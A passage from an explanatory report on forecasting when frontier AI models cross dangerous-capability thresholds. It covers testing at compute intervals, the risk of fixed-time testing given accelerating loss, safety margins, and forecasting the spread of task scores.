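Developers can reduce these risks by testing at intervals while they scale up. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% over a 13-fold increase in model size. If OpenAI had tested a new model after each doubling, it would have had three more measurements between those two sizes. On one smooth curve that follows Krajewski and colleagues' law, ten times the compute raises a score from 10% to 32%, but twice the compute raises it only to about 15%. A developer could stop at that point and decide what to do next.

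Testing at intervals as models scale works if the ability grows gradually between tests. If the ability appears all at once, the developer discovers it only after a model has crossed the threshold, though in a smaller model than if the developer had tested only at the end. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that tests may not be informative before a model has had further training. Until then, developers can measure loss on specialized scientific or technical text, but they still have to estimate the model's ability from that loss.

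Testing at fixed time intervals is riskier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. With a test every six months, the fall between tests would have grown from 0.011 to 0.078, which is nearly three times the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Testing after a set increase in compute or drop in loss avoids this problem, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning or better tools.

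### Safety margins and forecasts of the spread

A developer can also act well before it expects a model to reach a threshold. In the example above, a task's score has a standard deviation of 15.3 points. To be 99% sure that a given task's score stays below 75%, the developer would need a forecast average of at most 39%, a margin of 36 points. This margin would cause many false alarms, because a developer that stops at 39% could have safely continued, at least on that task, in 99 cases out of 100.

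The margin also has to allow for the pace of progress. Suppose developers agree to stop at a loss of 0.70 because they fear an ability that might appear at 0.68. The loss would fall that far in 11 months at OpenAI's old pace, but in less than seven weeks at the new pace. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that "the margin to the threshold is unclear", so a developer may not know how much of its margin is left.

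Finally, a forecaster can predict the spread of task scores as well as their average. For example, if the forecast average for 30 dangerous tasks is 60%, the forecaster might predict that about five will reach 75%. If the task-specific deviations are independent, the actual number should be between one and nine about 90% of the time. This is much more useful than the average alone, because the developer can expect some of the tasks to reach 75% and set aside staff and compute to deal with them.

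The result depends heavily on the standard deviation of the task-specific part, which the forecaster has to estimate from back-tests. At 10 points, each task has an 8% chance of reaching 75%, and at 20 points it has a 23% chance. If the back-tests use tasks that improve steadily, the forecaster will probably underestimate the standard deviation for tasks whose scores jump.

A forecast of the spread also doesn't identify the five tasks. A developer that must choose its safeguards before training can either prepare for all 30 or try to forecast each task separately and prepare for those with the highest risk.
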